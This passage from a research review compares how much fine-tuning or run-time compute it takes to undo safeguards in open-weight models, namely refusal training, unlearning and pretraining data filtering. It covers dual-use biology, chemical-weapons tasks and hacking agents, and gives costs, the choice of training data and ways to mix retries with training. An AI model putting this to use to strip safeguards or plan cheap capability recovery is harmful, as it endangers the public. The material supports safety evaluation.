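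O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models with scientific text from the filtered field. Each attack made two passes through 80,000 examples, totalling 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps. Two of the four attacks updated all parameters and the other two used LoRA. The filtered models' resistance lasted until the end, and the researchers say it exceeded that of the post-training defences by more than an order of magnitude.

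They also looked up how much training earlier studies used when attacking models of at least 1 billion parameters to recover dual-use biology knowledge. The table shows their own attack alongside four of the ten earlier studies. The last column is the largest batch size times the largest number of steps. These maxima may come from different experiments, so the true figure could be lower.

| Study | Different examples, at most | Batch size, at most | Steps, at most | Examples processed, at most |
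|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The new attack ran for ten times as many steps as the one by Qi and colleagues, but it processed only 2.5 times as many examples because its batches were smaller. The table shows how much training each study did, which can be much more than its attack needed. It omits Wallace and colleagues' attack on gpt-oss because they did not publish the number of examples or steps.

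The 10,000-step attack was cheap. By the 6ND formula, it used 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸), or about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. It took 17 hours on two H200s, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100. At the earlier price of $4.50 per GPU-hour, which is probably too low for an H200, that comes to about $150. The low end of Wallace and colleagues' assumed budget is more than 6,000 times as much. The experiment therefore shows that filtering withstands a poorly funded attacker using this kind of data, but not what a well-funded attacker could do.

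A better attacker might also restore more capability with the same $150. O'Brien and colleagues plot the average of their four attacks, while an attacker effort curve would use the best of them at each point. Their attacks also used scientific text as data, and in Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry attacks, textbooks worked far worse than a stronger model's answers. The chemistry attacks used much larger models, though, so that result may not apply here.

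A partial recovery would also be hard to detect in the biology scores. Many WMDP questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the two filtered models 34.7% and 33.9%, a gap of about nine points. Each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. In a harder format, where the model judges each answer without seeing the other options, the filtered models scored about as well as chance.

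The clearest evidence that filtering removes knowledge more thoroughly than post-training defences comes from training on unrelated text. O'Brien and colleagues repeated the attack with Wikipedia articles in place of the biology text. The filtered models' hazardous knowledge did not improve, but circuit breaking, a post-training defence that disrupts the model's processing of harmful text, quickly became ineffective. Łucki and colleagues had earlier seen the same fast recovery with the unlearning methods RMU and NPO. If training on unrelated data restores a capability, the model still had it. Evaluators can run this test without collecting hazardous material.

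When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before the question, the filtered models could use it about as well as the unfiltered one. An attacker who already has the right document may therefore not need to train the model, although they could also read the document themselves. Circuit breaking prevented the model from using the passage, but no defence tested in the study withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

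The other gap is in the model's willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues attacked a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. After five passes of fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful examples, it was only slightly more resistant than its unfiltered counterpart. Complying with a harmful request depends more on a style of response than on any particular fact, and a model can learn that style from almost any text.

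### Filtered tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens about medicine, which they used as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field. A document about farming may contain one sentence about a disease, so dropping the whole document wastes useful text, while keeping it lets some of the unwanted knowledge through. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

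The study compared two forms of token filtering with document filtering and with RMU applied to an unfiltered model. Loss masking keeps medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder.

In the attack, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss on medical text matched that of the unfiltered model. They chose a learning rate separately for each model, which makes the comparison fairer than one shared setting would. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed the fewest tokens. The filtered models needed the following multiples of that amount:

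- document filtering: 1.5 times as many
- loss masking: 3 times as many
- token removal: 13 times as many

At the start of the attack, the RMU model had much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, but its loss fell steeply almost at once, while theirs fell gradually. One would expect this if RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge and filtering had mostly kept the models from learning it.

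The gap between RMU and filtering widened as the models grew. The fine-tuning needed fell as a share of pretraining compute for every method, and it fell fastest for RMU. The total compute needed can still rise when the share falls. If, hypothetically, one model used 100 times as much pretraining compute as another and the share were a tenth as large, the attack would take ten times as much compute. The largest model in the experiment was small by current standards, so the trend would have to continue well beyond the sizes tested to apply to leading open-weight models.

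The paper's 7,000-fold slowdown refers to pretraining compute. Rathi and Radford found that an unfiltered model would do as badly on medical text as the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal if it were trained with only about 1/7,000 of the compute.

An attacker does not have to repeat that pretraining, so the 7,000-fold slowdown from token removal greatly overstates the extra work they face. They start with a model that already knows language and much else, and they can train it on nothing but medical text. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold in pretraining compute, which makes token removal look more than 200 times as strong. But when the same models are compared by fine-tuning tokens, the attacker needs less than nine times as many to overcome token removal as to overcome document filtering (13 ÷ 1.5).

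The 1.5-fold figure for document filtering also seems to conflict with the more than tenfold advantage reported in *Deep Ignorance*. One likely reason is that Rathi and Radford measured the recovery of all the lost performance, while models unlearned with RMU recover most of it early. In Łucki and colleagues' model, ten examples restored 92% of the lost score. A target of 90% recovery might therefore show a much larger advantage for filtering than a target of 100%. The studies also differ in the breadth of the field, the strictness of the filter and the post-training defences they used for comparison, and nobody has separated these effects.

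### The three levels side by side

| Source | How the capability was removed | Model and test | Attacker's training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | Refusal training | 7 billion parameters; biology questions, % correct | 10 unrelated examples | 27.9 to 57.0 (originally 64.4) |
| Zloczower and colleagues | Refusals with added defences | 7 to 8 billion; usefulness of harmful answers, 0 to 1 | 27,000 examples processed | Average rise of 0.372 |
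| Łucki and colleagues | Unlearning with RMU | 7 billion; biology questions, % correct | 10 unrelated examples | 29.9 to 61.6 (originally 64.4) |
| Chen and colleagues | Unlearning with FRP | 1 billion; facts about fictional authors, extraction strength, 0 to 1 | 10 epochs, including the forgotten facts | 0.062 to 0.752 (never taught: 0.365) |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtered documents | 6.9 billion; biology questions, % correct | 305 million tokens of biology text | Resistance lasted to the end |
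| Rathi and Radford | Filtered documents | 1.8 billion; loss on medical text | 1.5 times the tokens needed after RMU | Matched the unfiltered model |
| Rathi and Radford | Removed tokens | 1.8 billion; loss on medical text | 13 times the tokens needed after RMU | Matched the unfiltered model |

The amounts of training in this table are not directly comparable, because some are the amount that reached a target and others are where the researchers stopped. Zloczower and colleagues' attackers had usually raised harmfulness long before example 27,000, so that row overstates the effort. In *Deep Ignorance*, training stopped at 305 million tokens, before full recovery, which could take slightly or vastly more.

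The attackers' data also differed. Ten unrelated examples can only uncover what a model already has, but Chen and colleagues' attack data included the facts being tested. In the rows on refusals, the attacker's goal also differed. Zloczower and colleagues scored useful answers to harmful requests in general, many of which need no rare knowledge, while the biology test measures knowledge whether or not the model would normally share it.

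Comparisons within one study are more reliable, because the model, the test and the attack stay the same. On Zephyr-7B, RMU was no harder to undo than refusal training. On the 6.9-billion-parameter models, filtering held up longer under attack than circuit breaking. On the 1.8-billion-parameter models, removing tokens was harder to undo than filtering documents. No study here compares attacks on refusal training, unlearning and filtering using the same model and the same data.

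Such a study would be affordable because O'Brien and colleagues have released the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. An evaluator could therefore skip pretraining, the expensive part, which took about 15,600 H100-hours per model, or $70,000 at $4.50 an hour. The evaluator could apply refusal training and unlearning to copies of the unfiltered model, then attack every version at a series of budgets. The longest runs would cost about $150 each. The released models have had no formal instruction training, so the evaluator would first have to give all the versions the same basic training in answering requests, then add refusals to one of them.

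## How chemistry and biology scores rise with fine-tuning

Kaunismaa and colleagues measured how chemistry scores change with the amount of training data. They made 10,000 harmless chemistry examples, drew random subsets of different sizes, and trained Llama 3.3 70B separately on each subset. They tested every version on the same eight chemical-weapons tasks and calculated how much of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet the training had closed.

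Scores generally rose with more data. On some tasks they levelled off at about 500 examples, but on three of the eight they were still rising at 10,000.

Even the largest of these runs was cheap. The 5,000 examples in the researchers' main dataset averaged about 1,900 tokens. If the examples in these runs were of similar length, one pass through 10,000 of them would take a little under 6 H100-hours, or about $26 at the earlier price of $4.50 an hour. Generating them at the assumed $15 per million tokens would cost about $290. For 500 examples, training and generation together would cost about $16. The experiment therefore covers attacks costing up to roughly $320, not counting labour or failed runs, and does not show where scores on the three rising tasks would level off.

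### Averages over tasks

Averaging the tasks can give a misleading picture of diminishing returns. Suppose, using invented numbers, that all eight tasks gain 10 points per doubling of the data up to 500 examples, after which five stop improving and the other three continue at the same rate. The average gain then falls to 3.75 points per doubling, even though three of the tasks have not slowed.

| Examples | Each of the five tasks | Each of the three tasks | Average of all eight |
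|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 20 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 250 | 30 | 10 | 22.5 |
| 500 | 40 | 20 | 32.5 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 30 | 36.3 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 40 | 40.0 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 50 | 43.8 |
| 8,000 | 40 | 60 | 47.5 |

After 500 examples, the average gains only 3.75 points per doubling instead of 10, because five tasks have stopped improving while the other three haven't slowed at all. The last column alone therefore suggests diminishing returns, although no single task slows in this way. Reaching a score of 50 takes 4,000 examples for the three rising tasks and more than 8,000 for the average. The other five tasks will never reach it if they stay flat.

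The relevant column depends on the attacker, because the eight real tasks cover different stages of the work. If an attacker needs help with only one stage, the curve for that task matters most. An attacker who needs help with every stage is limited by the weakest one. The average is of little use in either case, so a claim of diminishing returns should name the task and the range of budgets.

It is unclear why the real tasks differed. The model may already have known most of what the tasks that plateaued required, so that a few hundred examples were enough to elicit it, while the other tasks required new knowledge. Alternatively, the grader may have failed to detect further improvements. With only eight tasks, a plateau on one may not generalize to similar requests. The smaller datasets also may not have been subsets of the larger ones, which would add noise between neighbouring points.

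### Which examples

The subject of the examples mattered a great deal. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained the same Llama model on data from several harmless fields and tested it on the same weapons tasks. Five of the results were:

| Field of the training data | Average share of the gap recovered, % | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One branch of inorganic chemistry | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| Inorganic chemistry in general | 11.2 | 3.5 |
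| Biology | 16.9 | 4.1 |
| Chemistry related to the target | 28.6 | 4.9 |
| Harmless chemistry closest to the target | 33.7 | 3.6 |

The field closest to the target recovered more than four times as much of the gap as the one at the top of the table. The exact order is less certain, because the two most useful fields differ by 5.1 points and the standard error of that difference is about 6. Biology recovered more of the gap than inorganic chemistry, which the researchers consider closer to the target, but that could also be chance.

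Even the closest harmless data only partly substituted for harmful data. Training on harmful chemistry that excluded the chemicals in the test tasks recovered 50.9%.

The source of the examples also mattered. Training models on answers they had generated themselves, using 7.1 to 8.9 million tokens, produced small or negative gains. The main dataset was only slightly larger, at 9.7 million tokens, and recovered 38.8% on Llama 3.3 70B. In another experiment, 4,035 examples written by a newer teacher model recovered 49.0%, more than the 5,000 examples in the main dataset did.

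The number of examples therefore measures effort only if the evaluator also states which examples were used. If scores rose 4 points with each doubling of the data (an invented rate), the 26-point difference between the closest field and the least useful one in the table would equal between six and seven doublings, or roughly 95 times as much data. In practice, data from a distant field might never close the difference. The evaluator should use the closest data that the assumed attacker could get, because a curve based on anything else will make the attack look harder than it is.

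### Related viruses in a genome model

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found a similar effect of distance in Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences instead of text. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on some of the excluded viruses and tested it on relatives they had held back. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the real sequence a higher probability.

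In the first test, Evo 2 was fine-tuned on viruses from one genus, with a single species left out. Within 50 steps, perplexity on the excluded species fell to the level of harmless sequences from Evo 2's original training data. This happened in both genera tested, and the 50 steps took 0.72 H100-hours, or about $3.

They then held back a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family. In one family, 1,000 steps reduced perplexity by about 20%, but it stayed higher than for the harmless sequences. In the other, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. An attacker without data on a particular species could therefore use data on its close relatives instead, but more distant relatives were much less useful, even with 20 to 40 times as many steps.

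A model can have low perplexity and still be far from able to design a virus. A second measure, closer to practical use than perplexity, tested how well the model ranked the effects of mutations in viruses that infect humans. After 2,000 steps, or 28.9 H100-hours, the average rank correlation with laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164. That is a large relative gain for about $130, but the correlation is still weak.

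The researchers also predicted mutation effects without fine-tuning Evo 2. They fitted a simple linear model to its internal activations, which predicted the effects about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. An effort curve that included only fine-tuning would leave out this lower-effort method.

### The cost of recovery as models grow

The newest of these studies is *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026). They trained protein models of five sizes from scratch, with and without viral proteins, and then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed proteins. They counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size, and they report the compute needed to reach that threshold in exaFLOP (10¹⁸ FLOP).

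The researchers tested the models on two tasks, filling in hidden parts of viral proteins and predicting the effects of mutations. Most of the results are ranges because they scored the models only every few hundred steps.

| Parameters | Filling in hidden parts, exaFLOP | Predicting mutation effects, exaFLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | Under 0.15 |
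| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | 4.8 to 7.1 |

Recovery costs more for larger models, but it is still cheap for the largest one. The researchers estimate that the most expensive case takes 12 to 20 H100-hours, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. That is less than half a percent of the model's pretraining compute by the 6ND formula, compared with the European Commission's threshold of a third for a new provider.

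Larger models need more fine-tuning compute partly because each token takes more compute, and partly because they lose more through filtering and so have more to regain. Between 150 million and 650 million parameters, the total fine-tuning compute rose at least ninefold while the compute per token rose only about fourfold, so the larger model clearly needed more tokens. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the total rose by a factor of three to six and the compute per token by a factor of 4.1. That range is too wide to tell whether the 3-billion-parameter model needed more tokens.

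Maiwald and colleagues note that the share of tokens rose with size in the protein models, whereas Rathi and Radford found that the fine-tuning needed in language models fell as a share of pretraining. All five sizes of protein model had the same amount of pretraining data, about 315 billion tokens, and each result comes from a single training run, so I wouldn't extrapolate either trend to much larger models.

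As with the chemistry tasks, the compute needed depended on what the researchers tested. The 650-million-parameter model had recovered on two groups of viral proteins by the first checkpoint, at 0.6 exaFLOP or less. Recovery on another group took nearly seven times that amount or more.

The dollar figures leave out the cost of finding and preparing the data. This omission is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. The researchers tried only one kind of attack, full fine-tuning on the removed proteins, and a cheaper one may exist.

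Maiwald and colleagues also suggest a lower cost for the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. They read the 17 hours on two H200s as the total for all four fine-tuning runs, which would put a single run at about $50 rather than the $150 estimated earlier. The 6ND formula supports this reading, since it gives about 9 H100-hours for one run.

### OpenAI's biology run on gpt-oss

In the biology part of their August 2025 study, Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b to use a web browser and answer biology questions, some of them based on data from experts. They plot the model's score on long-form questions about biological threats against the number of reinforcement learning steps. The model refused most of these questions at first, but by the end of training it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

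Wallace and colleagues say that most of the improvement in biology came from the end of refusals and from the browsing tool, rather than from new biological skill. Anyone can give a downloaded model a browser, so the model should have one at every point on the curve, including the non-refusing version at zero steps.

The long-form questions were also among the tests where the model did best against experts. OpenAI's model card gives expert scores for all but the first of the five biology tests below:

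| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | About 20% | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA, finding errors in published lab protocols | 42% (median); 54% (consensus) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench, finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

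The baseline for the long-form questions comes from a paper by Wallace and colleagues, who also describe the 54% on ProtocolQA as an 80th-percentile score, not a consensus score. The distinction matters because on the tacit-knowledge test, the same model scores above one of these expert standards and below the other.

The model remained weakest at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had added training data for this skill. However, the TroubleshootingBench result is based on only 52 questions, so a score near 36% has a standard error of almost 7 points. A model that scores a few points below the threshold may actually have reached it.

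Open-weight models no longer need fine-tuning to pass an expert baseline on a knowledge test. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, reports that a score of 33% on its molecular biology test beats the median expert. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 13 open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, scored between 43.2% and 59.3% on this test with no added training. Reflection AI cautions that the test covers question answering and can't show whether a model could help someone complete laboratory work.

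### What the gpt-oss curve leaves open

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could reach. Their training dataset was fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills, because collecting more requires careful work by experts. They also point out that many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge of the world than on reasoning. Further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might therefore add more than reinforcement learning did.

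There is weak evidence against quick gains from such pretraining. OpenAI roughly halved the biology data in several of gpt-oss's pretraining datasets, but did not do this for o4-mini, one of its closed models. After both models were trained in the same way not to refuse, they performed about equally well on biology. But halving a dataset may leave most of the facts in it somewhere, so we can learn little from the comparison about documents that the filter removed completely.

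In tests run with SecureBio, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. But the researchers had not fine-tuned the DeepSeek model, so this compares a point well along one model's effort curve with the start of another's. They acknowledge that they are underestimating the worst case for the other open-weight models.

The curve's horizontal axis shows training steps, not dollars or FLOP, so it doesn't show how much compute or money each point took. A reinforcement learning step can be almost any size. For example, one hypothetical 100-step run on gpt-oss-120b might use 64 attempts of 5,000 tokens per step, while another uses 1,024 attempts of 40,000 tokens. At 8N FLOP per token, the first would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the second about 1.7 × 10²⁰, or about $4 and $520 at the earlier prices, before allowing for slower text generation.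 Both runs would look equally long on the plot. The assumed seven-figure budget is only a limit on what the attacker could spend, so it doesn't show what this run cost.

The axis is also linear, so a curve that gains the same number of points from every doubling of steps appears to level off, even though its returns are not diminishing in the sense used here. Wei and colleagues' Evo 2 study reports GPU-hours as well as steps. The GPU-hours it gives for 50 and 2,000 steps both work out to about 52 seconds of H100 time per step, so a reader can convert the whole axis to GPU time.

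## How cyber scores respond to training and to run-time compute

Grading was a weak point in the chemistry and biology studies, because automatic graders missed many errors and experts were expensive. Hacking skill is much easier to score. Most tests use capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system or decode a file to find a hidden string, the flag. A program checks the model's answer against the correct string, so nobody has to judge the answer's quality.

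Attackers can tell just as easily when they have succeeded, so they can retry until an attempt works, or save their successes and train the model on them. Many also have money for compute. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that ransomware alone brings in over a billion dollars a year. But retrying requires a target that the attacker can reset, such as a copy of a program on their own computer. A login page, by contrast, may lock the account after a few failures.

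### Five ways to spend 8 GPU-hours

Wei and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024. They ran it as an agent, with software passing the model's commands to a computer and returning the output. An attempt normally ended after 20 of these exchanges, or rounds. They divided 90 usable challenges from InterCode CTF, a high-school-level benchmark, into 54 for development and 36 for testing, with a similar spread of difficulty in each set.

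They compared five ways to spend compute, two before the attack and three during it. The last column shows how many attempts at each test challenge fit within 8 H100-hours.

| Method | When the attacker pays | What changes | Attempts within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | During the attack | Nothing; the agent starts again | 33 |
| Longer attempts | During the attack | More rounds per attempt | 5, at 50 rounds each |
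| Prompt refinement | During the attack | The model rewrites its instructions after each failure | 15 |
| Self-training | Before the attack | Fine-tuning on the model's own successes | 3 |
| Workflow refinement | Before the attack | The model redesigns the steps the agent follows | 3 |

Their score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If s of n recorded attempts at a challenge succeeded, the estimate is

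pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 3 successes in 12 attempts, for example, pass@1 is 25% and pass@5 is 84%.

More attempts and more rounds both raised the score, with diminishing returns. In long attempts, the agent often got stuck repeating the same command.

After 5 epochs of self-training on its 33 successful runs, the model beat the original on the test set at every number of attempts Wei and colleagues compared. After 10 epochs, it did better on the development set with a single attempt but worse on both sets with many attempts, because its attempts had become too similar.

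Variety matters when an attacker can retry. In a hypothetical example, one model has a 50% chance of solving each of two challenges, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both average 50% on a single attempt, but with three independent attempts the first model reaches 87.5% and the second stays at 50%. An evaluator who chooses a checkpoint by its single-attempt score may therefore miss the one that is most useful to such an attacker.

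The original agent scored 0.58 on a single attempt. Within 8 H100-hours, the best method, prompt refinement, raised this by more than 40% to above 0.81, or at least 29 of the 36 challenges instead of about 21. Prompt refinement leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so this gain reflects run-time compute, and plotting it as the effect of 8 GPU-hours of fine-tuning would be a mistake.

Part of the gain also comes from allowing more attempts, because the baseline gets one per challenge and refinement gets up to 15. Repeating the original prompt also helped a lot, though less than refining it. With only 36 challenges, a score of 0.58 has a standard error of about 0.08. The published intervals omit this uncertainty because they reflect only variation between attempts, not the choice of challenges.

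If the attacker cannot reset the target, prompt refinement and repeated attempts are impossible, and most of the gain disappears. Longer attempts still help, but the score stopped rising at 40 rounds, which took 2.53 GPU-hours. Self-training and workflow refinement also remain possible, because the attacker can do both on practice targets.

The distinction is less clear in practice. If the target runs public software, an attacker may be able to install the same version, try attacks on that copy until one works, and then use that attack once on the real system.

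### OpenAI's cyber run on gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues put most of their effort into training. They trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning on 264 CTF challenges and gave it a terminal and a web browser. To prevent cheating, they blocked every website they could find that hosted solutions and any page containing a challenge's flag.

On the professional challenges, the score rose slightly but stayed within the original model's confidence interval. (The paper calls its intervals 95%, but they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which would make them 90% intervals.) No other method tried in the paper added more than four percentage points. The other methods included supervised fine-tuning on successful runs by a precursor of OpenAI's o3, and having the model propose several commands at each step and pick the best.

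They also tested the model on five simulated networks, where an attack requires a chain of steps. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. A test that no model can pass can't detect a small improvement, so this is weak evidence about the effect of training.

To estimate how far retries could go, Wallace and colleagues fitted

pass@k = 100 × [1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)],

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α measures how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, they are fully independent, and if it is lower, later attempts tend to repeat earlier failures. Going from 50% to 75% multiplies the number of attempts by 2^(1/α), which is 2 when α is 1 and 4 when α is 0.5.

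Wallace and colleagues' fit predicts that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. This extrapolation assumes that the model would eventually solve every challenge, so the real number could be much higher, or 75% could be out of reach. They think that a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for vulnerabilities, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

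### Why the results differ

OpenAI's assumed attacker gained less than Wei and colleagues' despite having far more money, so budget can't explain the difference. Much of it comes from how the studies count attempts. Wei and colleagues' headline result compares one attempt before with up to 15 after. OpenAI's intervals use 12 attempts per challenge for both the original and the fine-tuned model, so retrying doesn't inflate the measured gain. It is fairer to compare Wei and colleagues' self-training, which helped consistently, with OpenAI's reinforcement learning, whose effect was too small to distinguish from noise.

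Task difficulty may explain some of the remaining difference. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 486 successful runs and tested it at three levels. Most of those runs were probably well within reach of a stronger model.

| Benchmark | Level | Challenges | Before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode CTF | High school | 91 | 65.9 | 83.5 |
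| NYU CTF Bench | University | 192 | 4.7 | 10.4 |
| Cybench | Professional | 40 | 5.0 | 17.5 |

Scores rose by the most points on the high-school challenges, the level that Wei and colleagues used. But the model also went from solving about two of the 40 professional challenges to about seven, so fine-tuning can help on hard challenges too.

The starting model probably matters more. Most of OpenAI's biology gains came from ending refusals and adding a browser, but neither helped much with the cyber tasks. The original gpt-oss never refused them. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent before release, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised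 that more cyber training added little.

However, earlier agent training can also leave a model with more to gain. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 family on the same hacking data. The average score rose from 23.2% to 27.9% for a general-purpose model, and from 12.7% to 26.3% for a model already trained as a software-engineering agent. The second model apparently started much lower because its earlier training had made it too specialised, and the hacking data mostly let it catch up.

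OpenAI's explanation is therefore plausible for broad agent training, but these studies don't test it. A direct test would apply the same cyber training to two versions of gpt-oss, one saved before its agent training and one after.

### More training data

The CTF-Dojo study also measured scores at several dataset sizes. Qwen3-32B's average over the three benchmarks rose from 22.0% with no training to 31.9% after training on all 486 runs, and the researchers describe the rise as nearly linear. If a score rises linearly with the number of examples, returns don't diminish, and each doubling of the data adds twice as many points as the one before.

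That rate can't continue for long, because 9,464 runs would then add 193 percentage points. The *Cyber-Zero* dataset has that many runs, and training on it raised the same model's average to 33.4%, only 1.5 points higher than with CTF-Dojo's 486 runs.

The datasets in this comparison differ in quality as well as size, though. The CTF-Dojo runs captured real flags on working systems. For *Cyber-Zero*, one language model played the hacker and another played the computer, with published solutions as a guide. Small models scored higher with the larger dataset than with the smaller one, by 4.3 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.4 points for the 14-billion-parameter model.

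Training on either dataset is cheap. Both studies capped runs at 32,768 tokens and trained for two epochs. By the 6ND formula, training the 32-billion-parameter model on the 486 runs would take at most about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or roughly $20 at the earlier price. Training it on the 9,464 runs would cost at most about $370. These figures leave out the cost of generating the data and the extra compute that very long examples need.

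Training on small datasets sometimes had no effect or slightly lowered scores. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 19.8% after training on 100 CTF-Dojo runs, compared with 20.1% before. After training on a tenth of the *Cyber-Zero* challenges, it solved 58.2% of InterCode CTF, two challenges fewer than before training, but with the full set it reached 73.6%.

Using three simulated runs for each published solution instead of one also raised the same model's score on the university-level challenges from 5.7% to 9.9%.

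Training can greatly improve a model's performance on a narrow task. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to gain full control of a Linux computer from an ordinary user account. Supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 successful runs by a stronger open-weight model raised the share of attempts that succeeded within 20 rounds from 40.8% to 79.2%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 93.3%.

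The final model succeeded in 93.3% of 120 runs, ten on each of 12 test scenarios. All eight failures were on the one family of weaknesses that the researchers had deliberately left out of training. An attacker who can guess what kind of weakness a target has may therefore need much less effort than one who wants a general hacking agent.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the cyber scores of two open-weight models rose steadily during reinforcement learning. The company spent $2.6 million on the larger model and $0.9 million on the smaller one. One training step on the larger model used roughly 10²¹ FLOP, more than 80 times what Wei and colleagues' whole budget could buy.

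These runs suggest that large-scale training can still improve a recent model's hacking skills. But the runs mixed cyber tasks with coding, office and visual tasks, so the totals don't show how much training the cyber gains alone required. The cyber benchmark is also Xiaomi's own. The runs were part of the models' original development, so they don't show how much an attacker could add after release.

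### The best mix at each budget

For cyber tasks, an evaluator should plot the best combination of training and run-time spending at each total budget, as well as the usual attacker effort curve with run-time compute held fixed. Let t be the amount spent on training, r the run-time spending per target and m the number of targets. The best score for a total budget B is

G(B) = max { S(t, r) : t + m × r ≤ B }.

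The attacker pays for training once but for run-time compute at every target, so the best mix of the two depends on the number of targets, m. It also depends on whether the attacker can reset the targets.

Suppose an attempt costs $1 and succeeds 5% of the time, and that $50 of fine-tuning raises this to 15%. Attempts are independent, and all the numbers are invented. For a single target, the chances of success are:

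| Total budget | Can reset, untrained | Can reset, trained | One attempt, untrained | One attempt, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 64% | Too expensive | 5% | Too expensive |
| $60 | 95% | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| $100 | 99% | Over 99% | 5% | 15% |

An attacker who can reset and retry does better without training until the budget reaches about $73, by which point retries alone succeed almost 98% of the time. If the attacker gets only one attempt, training triples the chance of success as soon as the attacker can afford it.

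With 100 targets, training costs 50 cents per target. At $10.50 per target, the trained model gets ten attempts and succeeds on 80% of targets, while the untrained model succeeds on 40% with ten attempts. Real attempts at the same target tend to fail in similar ways, so retries help less than in this example.

Published results also show that retries help more on some challenges than on others. On the university-level challenges in *Cyber-Zero*, the untrained 14-billion-parameter model solved 2.0% with one attempt and 3.0% with two, while the fine-tuned version solved 7.7% with one. Training therefore added almost six percentage points, compared with one for a second attempt. Retries helped much more on Wei and colleagues' easier challenges, where the untrained agent already solved more than half.

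Training can also make each attempt shorter. Normann and colleagues' trained model succeeded in 78.3% of runs within five rounds, while the untrained model succeeded in 40.8% within 20 rounds.

If training costs T and lowers the expected cost per success from a to b, it pays for itself after T/(a − b) successes. Normann and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly 700 successes, but they compared their model with Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model that costs about 83 times as much per success. An attacker deciding whether to fine-tune a model would instead set a to that model's cost per success before fine-tuning.

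Some open-weight models can now reach high cyber scores through run-time spending alone. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested DeepSeek v4 Flash on Cybench without fine-tuning. It solved 76.1% of challenges with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10, and it never refused. GPT-5.5, a closed model, gained only 2.6 percentage points from the same increase, because it solved most challenges for less than $0.80.

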